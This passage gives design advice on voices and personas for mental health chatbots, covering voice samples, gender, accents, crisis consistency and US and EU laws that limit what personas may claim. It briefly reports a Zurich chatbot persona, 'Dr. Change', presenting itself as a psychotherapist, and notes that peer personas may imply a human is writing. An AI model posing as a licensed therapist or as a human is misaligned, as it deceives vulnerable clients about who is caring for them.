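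Samples should be short, equally loud and identical in wording, so that clients compare only the voices. A line like "That sounds exhausting. How long has it been going on?" is a better sample than a cheerful greeting, because it is closer to what the client will hear and nearly any voice sounds fine in a greeting. The app should also shuffle the order, so that clients in a hurry don't all pick the same voice. One short description per voice is enough, since people coped badly when choosing between pencils that differed in six ways. The description should mention gender if the voice has an obvious one, so that a client who dreads male voices can avoid them without playing the samples.

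An app shouldn't guess a client's gender from their name and pick a voice to match. Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany, and many people sign up with a nickname. A guess of male or female is always wrong for a non-binary client. Even a correct guess doesn't show which voice a client wants, since many people don't choose an agent of their own gender. Asking clients which voice they would like is simpler and doesn't require them to state their gender.

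Non-binary voices and regional accents will seldom be the most popular options, so a designer who ranks voices by popularity will cut them first. They may still bring in more clients than another standard voice would, if they suit people whom no other voice suits. An accent that reminds one client of home may remind another of a family they are trying to get away from, so the app should let clients choose an accent rather than assign one based on where they live.

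Switching voice or persona must not erase what the client has already said, or many clients will stay with a voice they dislike. The history should be tied to the client's account, with a separate option to start afresh for clients who don't want the new persona to use it.

In a crisis, such as when a client mentions suicide, every persona should ask the same questions about immediate danger and give the same contacts for help, whether it is a joking peer or a formal expert. The chatbot can keep its usual voice, since a sudden switch to an unfamiliar, official-sounding one could frighten someone who has just admitted wanting to die. Testers can check that the content matches by sending the same message to every persona and comparing the replies.

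### Legal limits on personas

The laws in force by December 2026 let designers choose a voice's gender, age and accent but limit what the persona may claim to be. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI systems from using terms, letters or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is providing the care. Nevada's AB 406, from 2025, applies to personas directly by barring a company from suggesting that its AI, or any avatar of it, is a therapist, counselor, psychiatrist or doctor.

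Illinois went further in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so whether it covers an app depends heavily on how the app describes itself.

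The Zurich chatbot's expert persona, "Dr. Change", presented himself as a psychotherapist, which would be hard to defend in any of these states. A coach persona is safer if the app doesn't describe the coaching as treatment. A peer persona claims no license, but if it says "I've been through this too", people may think that a person is writing, and a second group of laws covers that.

Utah's HB 452 requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is an AI before someone first uses it, when they return after more than seven days, and whenever they ask. New York requires companion chatbots to disclose this at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243 requires a clear notice that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. It also requires a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.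 Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

Whether a mental health app counts as a companion chatbot depends on each law's definition and on what the app does. An app whose persona acts as a friend and remembers the client from day to day is more likely to qualify than one that only teaches breathing exercises. Adding a friend persona to the options could therefore bring an app under rules that previously didn't apply.
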